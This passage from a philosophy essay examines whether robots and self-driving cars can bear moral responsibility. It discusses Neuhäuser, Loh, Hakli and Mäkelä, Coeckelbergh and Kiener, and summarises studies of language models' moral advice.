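Misselhorn's proposal for care robots avoids this by having the robot adjust to the values of the person it looks after. In *Roboterethik* she argues that one person may care more about privacy and another about avoiding health risks. This works well in a private home. On the road, though, the passenger's settings would determine how much danger the pedestrian faces, even though the pedestrian never agreed to them.

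A better candidate would be a machine that could revise the weights when someone gave it a good reason. Neuhäuser's argument doesn't rule out such a machine, since his fourth premise is about the current state of robotics. But the ability to revise the weights might still not be enough for responsibility. Brey (2014) expects that some future robots may be capable of moral deliberation and will still lack other features of full human agents.

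### Moral reasoning in language models

Language models discuss moral disagreements fluently, which gives some reason to doubt the fourth premise. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to one Moor had proposed. They asked Americans to rate ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", *The New York Times* advice column. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. By Moor's standard, this is evidence of competence, at least at giving advice. But the ratings measure how good the reasons sounded to readers, and a model could produce good-sounding reasons for whatever verdict it had already reached.

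*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares several models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 people from a representative American sample. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than the people did.

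A second study, with 474 people, varied the wording so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Most of the models leaned toward "no" either way, so they could reverse their advice when only the phrasing of the question changed. The people did not show this pattern. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Comparisons between models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training was the likely source of the biases.

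This is fairly strong evidence that those models were not deliberating. The reasons for and against breaking a promise are the same whether someone asks "Should I break it?" or "Should I keep it?", so an adviser whose answer depends on the wording is not responding to the reasons alone. People are also inconsistent, and they shared the models' bias toward inaction. The models predate the current generation, and later ones may well be more consistent.

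But consistency alone wouldn't meet Neuhäuser's condition, since the car with a fixed speed limit is perfectly consistent. A more direct test would give a model a good and a bad objection to its verdict, stated with equal confidence, and check whether only the good one changed the verdict.

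## Robots in responsible groups, and how later authors used the idea

Neuhäuser denies that robots are responsible, but he ends the abstract of the 2015 chapter by saying that it is still possible "to integrate robots into responsible groups without conceptualizing them as moral agents themselves".

A police dog shows how this could work. The dog follows the unit's procedures, and the officers rely on what it finds. If it bites a bystander, the handler and the police force have to answer for the bite, but nobody expects the dog to. A robot could belong to a hospital ward or a car company in a similar way.

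A group can be responsible as a single agent, as Neuhäuser thinks companies are, or its members can each have some of the responsibility. On the first kind, the chapter's reference list includes his own book on companies. On the second, it includes two works each by the political philosophers Iris Marion Young and David Miller on how to distribute responsibility. Any account of how their work applies to robots is a reconstruction.

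### Young and Miller on sharing out responsibility

Young's best-known example is the sweatshop. Young thinks a shopper who buys a cheap shirt is responsible because her purchases help to sustain a system that harms factory workers, even though she hasn't mistreated any of them and no court would convict her. This responsibility is a duty to join others in changing the system, rather than blame. How much each person should do depends on factors such as their power and how much they benefit.

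The driving habits of thousands of cars are a problem similar to structural injustice, though a single car accident is not a structural injustice. Young's approach focuses mainly on what happens from now on in the street with the vans. The carmaker has the most power, since it can update every car it has sold. Owners benefit from the faster trips, and the delivery firm could park its vans elsewhere. All of them might have a duty to make the street safer, even if none of them did anything wrong.

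Miller starts from someone who needs help and asks who must provide it. The candidates include whoever caused the harm, whoever is to blame for it, whoever is best able to help, and members of the victim's community. He thinks no single connection settles every case, so we have to weigh them. The pedestrian with the broken leg needs treatment and an income while she can't work. Even if nobody is to blame, the maker has a strong connection to her, because its product hurt her and it can afford to pay.

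A robot can help with the remedy without having a duty to. The car could call an ambulance and save its recordings of the accident, but the maker would have to ensure that it did.

### Loh's responsibility networks

Loh developed the group idea in the most detail, under the name "responsibility networks". She credits the concept to Neuhäuser's 2014 essay, "Robots and moral responsibility", not the 2015 chapter. Loh (2017) points out in *Verantwortung und Roboterethik* that Neuhäuser had not defined the term precisely, so most of the detail is hers.

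In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, Loh describes these networks as enormous arrangements in which it is hard to tell who is responsible, to what authority and under which norms. Her examples are the climate, the global financial market and road traffic. One party can have several roles, and may be responsible for one thing while someone else is responsible for that party. Her basic principle is that people are responsible to the extent that they have the necessary capacities, which are communication, autonomy and judgement. Nobody can be responsible for road traffic as a whole, so she divides it into smaller tasks, such as getting people to their destinations safely and preparing children for traffic.

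Applying Loh's list of parties in road traffic to the accident gives roughly the following result.

| Party | What they might have to answer for |
|---|---|
| Carmaker | Selling a car that keeps learning, without checking how its habits change |
| Programmers and designers | Setting no limit on how fast the car may learn to pass parked vehicles |
| Owner | Failing to report that the car was getting faster, if she had noticed |
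| Passenger | Almost nothing, since he could not steer or brake |
| Van drivers | Parking where they hid pedestrians from traffic |
| Pedestrian | Stepping out without looking, if she did, though the others still owe her an answer |
| Lawyers | Approving inadequate warnings to buyers |
| Driving instructors | Not teaching people how self-driving cars behave |
| The public | Tolerating this level of risk on residential streets |
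| Car | Nothing |

The passenger had all the mental capacities of a responsible person but no influence over the car, and Loh counts a "scope of influence" as part of autonomy. The maker had the most influence and probably the best chance of noticing the problem.

Loh says the car cannot be a bearer of responsibility because some humans are better qualified, but it can be an object of responsibility, since its maker and owner are responsible for what it does. She adds that it might even be an addressee, a party toward whom others are responsible. This is harder to accept because she gives such cars only instrumental value. An owner who skips a service wrongs the people the car might hit, not the car.

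Loh also assumes that self-driving cars don't learn, so she considers their autonomy strictly limited. She contrasts them with Cog, a robot that learned by trial and error that a toy car rolls only when pushed from the front or back. Calling Cog responsible, she writes, might be like calling a very young child responsible. The car in our example does learn, so it is closer to Cog. This makes little difference for now, since parents answer for very young children. But Loh expects that some very complex machines might one day resemble almost grown-up children, which would partly excuse the people who made them. Her exclusion of robots is therefore provisional, like Neuhäuser's.

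In a 2017 chapter on autonomous cars, Janina Loh and Wulf Loh treat the car and its driver as a "hybrid system" within the network. Together, the two can share a responsibility different from the engineers'. When traffic rules don't settle a moral choice, Loh and Loh hold the driver responsible for making it, as long as the car has something like a driver. This is sensible if the driver can tell the car how cautiously to drive. It doesn't help with the accident beside the vans, because the passenger had no controls and no human made the choice. The hybrid idea is therefore least useful for fully self-driving cars, where the worry about a responsibility gap is greatest.

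### Can a robot have a share of responsibility?

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä cite the 2015 chapter for the view that humans and machines can form hybrid agents, which meet the conditions of moral agency as a group. The robots in such a group would then carry some responsibility for their part in what it does. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this view.

The first concerns the origins of robots. It relies on the American philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks that autonomy depends on an agent's history as well as its present abilities. In one of Mele's examples, brainwashers secretly give a philosopher named Beth the same devotion to work that her colleague Ann developed herself over many years. Only Ann holds her values autonomously. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that being engineered undermines a robot's autonomy in a similar way, so even a robot with every capacity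 that moral agency requires would not be responsible.

One difficulty is that the car learned its habit of speeding past vans from driving, not from the engineers. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that the engineers still decided what the car would treat as an improvement. This reply works well for the car but would be less convincing for a machine that could revise its own aims after hearing a good objection. People don't choose their first values either, and we hold them responsible once they can question their upbringing.

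The argument would also be awkward for Neuhäuser to adopt. Hakli and Mäkelä adapted it from debates about collective responsibility, and it counts against holding companies responsible as well as robots. Founders write a company's aims into its statutes, much as engineers build aims into a machine. Neuhäuser holds companies responsible, so he would have to explain why their origins don't excuse them.

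Their second argument is that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. When two burglars use a crowbar, only the burglars are responsible. A robot is much more autonomous than a crowbar, but Hakli and Mäkelä think it lacks the kind of autonomy that matters for responsibility. Someone who agrees with Loh that the relevant capacities come in degrees might assign a little responsibility to a robot with a little judgement. But that would mean the robot is a moral agent to a small degree, which Hakli and Mäkelä deny.

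Neuhäuser probably does not disagree with this second argument. He says in the abstract that robots can join responsible groups without being moral agents. If a moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible, a robot with its own share of responsibility would be one. He would therefore be contradicting himself on Hakli and Mäkelä's reading, unless he uses "moral agent" more narrowly.

Hakli and Mäkelä may have concluded too quickly that a part of something responsible is itself partly responsible. They also cite the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson for the idea that machines could be partially responsible. In Hanson's example, as Loh reports it, two people intend to kill someone, and one of them chases the victim into the street, where a car runs the victim over. Hanson says that responsibility belongs to the people and the car together, not to the car alone.

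Loh's version, in which the car has a role but no responsibility, is closer to Neuhäuser's abstract. The abstract suggests that robots can belong to a responsible group without having a share of the responsibility, but it is too short to rule out Hakli and Mäkelä's reading. Loh's version is weak evidence about the 2015 chapter because she worked from the earlier essay and filled in the details herself.

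Neuhäuser's work on companies gives another reason to doubt that he had pairs like a driver and her car in mind. He counts a collective as an agent only if it has the fixed rules of an institution, which a carmaker has but a driver and her car lack. If he applied the same standard to robots, the responsible group in our example would be the carmaker, and the car would be part of its operations.

Even if the car has no share of the responsibility, one possible reason to call it part of the group rather than equipment is that the group can then treat the car's actions as its own. This reason goes beyond anything in the abstract. When a hammer slips, we can usually trace the accident to the person holding it, but no employee chose the speed at which the car passed the vans. If the company accepts that it drives through its cars, we can say that the company drove too fast even though no employee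 did. The company would need rules that treat the cars as acting but never as blameworthy, and that set out who reviews their behaviour, who can order changes and who speaks to the people they injure.

### Coeckelbergh and Loh's objection

Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, argue that proposals of this type don't solve the main problem. They don't cite Neuhäuser, but they criticise "network", "hybrid" and "shared" responsibility in general, including the approach Loh herself had adopted. The traditional concept of responsibility identifies responsible parties by their capacities. Replacing an individual with a network doesn't change this, because we still have to find someone in the network who has those capacities. If nobody does, calling the network responsible is inconsistent with the concept.

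Coeckelbergh and Loh suggest starting with the person who asks for an answer. Following the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, they think another person's appeal makes me responsible before anyone examines my capacities. A programmer who heard about the accident would first respond to the pedestrian rather than ask whether he could have foreseen it. They admit that this approach, which is based on personal encounters, does not easily extend to collective or global problems. The pedestrian might also reasonably want to know whether anyone had done something wrong, and she still wouldn't know even if everyone responded to her with concern.

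Neuhäuser could accept most of the objection. He uses a concept of responsibility based on desert, and he includes robots in groups because they don't qualify as responsible themselves. The objection is more serious for anyone who hopes that adding members to a group will produce capacities that no member has.

### Does the proposal close the responsibility gap?

Whether groups can close Matthias's gap depends on what kind of problem the gap is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes a true responsibility gap from the problem of "many hands". It illustrates the second with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized near Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship had design faults. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was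 working out who was responsible for what. A network like Loh's is useful for that, but not for a true gap, where nobody is responsible and so there is no responsibility to divide.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise concepts. In an "epistemic responsibility gap", it is hard to identify who is to blame. In a "control misalignment", control is wrongly distributed. The second concept fits the accident if the maker could have monitored the car's habits but gave nobody that job. A well-organised group could correct this before anyone was hurt, whether or not it would be to blame afterwards.

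Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that when AI causes harm, there is too much responsibility rather than too little. His notes don't mention Neuhäuser, but his argument raises the question whether we need the group proposal at all. By responsibility he means answerability, not blameworthiness. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The child's parents can reasonably ask him to explain what happened, and it would be callous of him to say that it had nothing to do with him.

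In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has designed software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car accelerates in fog, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, not just half of it. How much each contributed may affect the strength of their obligation to explain themselves, but not whether they have one.

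On this view, the maker, the programmer and the owner are all answerable for the pedestrian's broken leg. The owner's statement that she followed the manual is part of her answer and doesn't excuse her from giving one. The passenger is a harder case because it is unclear what he could have done to guard against the accident.

Kiener recognises that this abundance creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical, but picking out only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone can solve this by voluntarily taking responsibility, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable. A company is well placed to do this. A carmaker, for example, could announce in advance that it will answer for whatever its cars do, so that an injured pedestrian would know whom to ask. Neuhäuser's responsible groups would then have a practical use even if there were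 no responsibility gap.

Answerability is still less than the deserved blame Neuhäuser has in mind. Kiener replies that if we had a fair practice of answering for harm, we wouldn't need to look for blame unless the answers showed that someone was at fault. Suppose the pedestrian asks questions and learns that the company had records of the car speeding up over several months. Each employee saw only a few of them, and nobody was assigned to put them together. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a group of people has the necessary knowledge and control when its members lack them, but a company can organise itself to learn things that no employee knows. If it could easily have done so and didn't bother, it may deserve blame that no individual deserves. The group then does more than divide responsibility its members already had. But if the company monitored its cars carefully and still couldn't have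 caught the habit, nobody deserves blame for the accident, and making the car part of the group doesn't change that.
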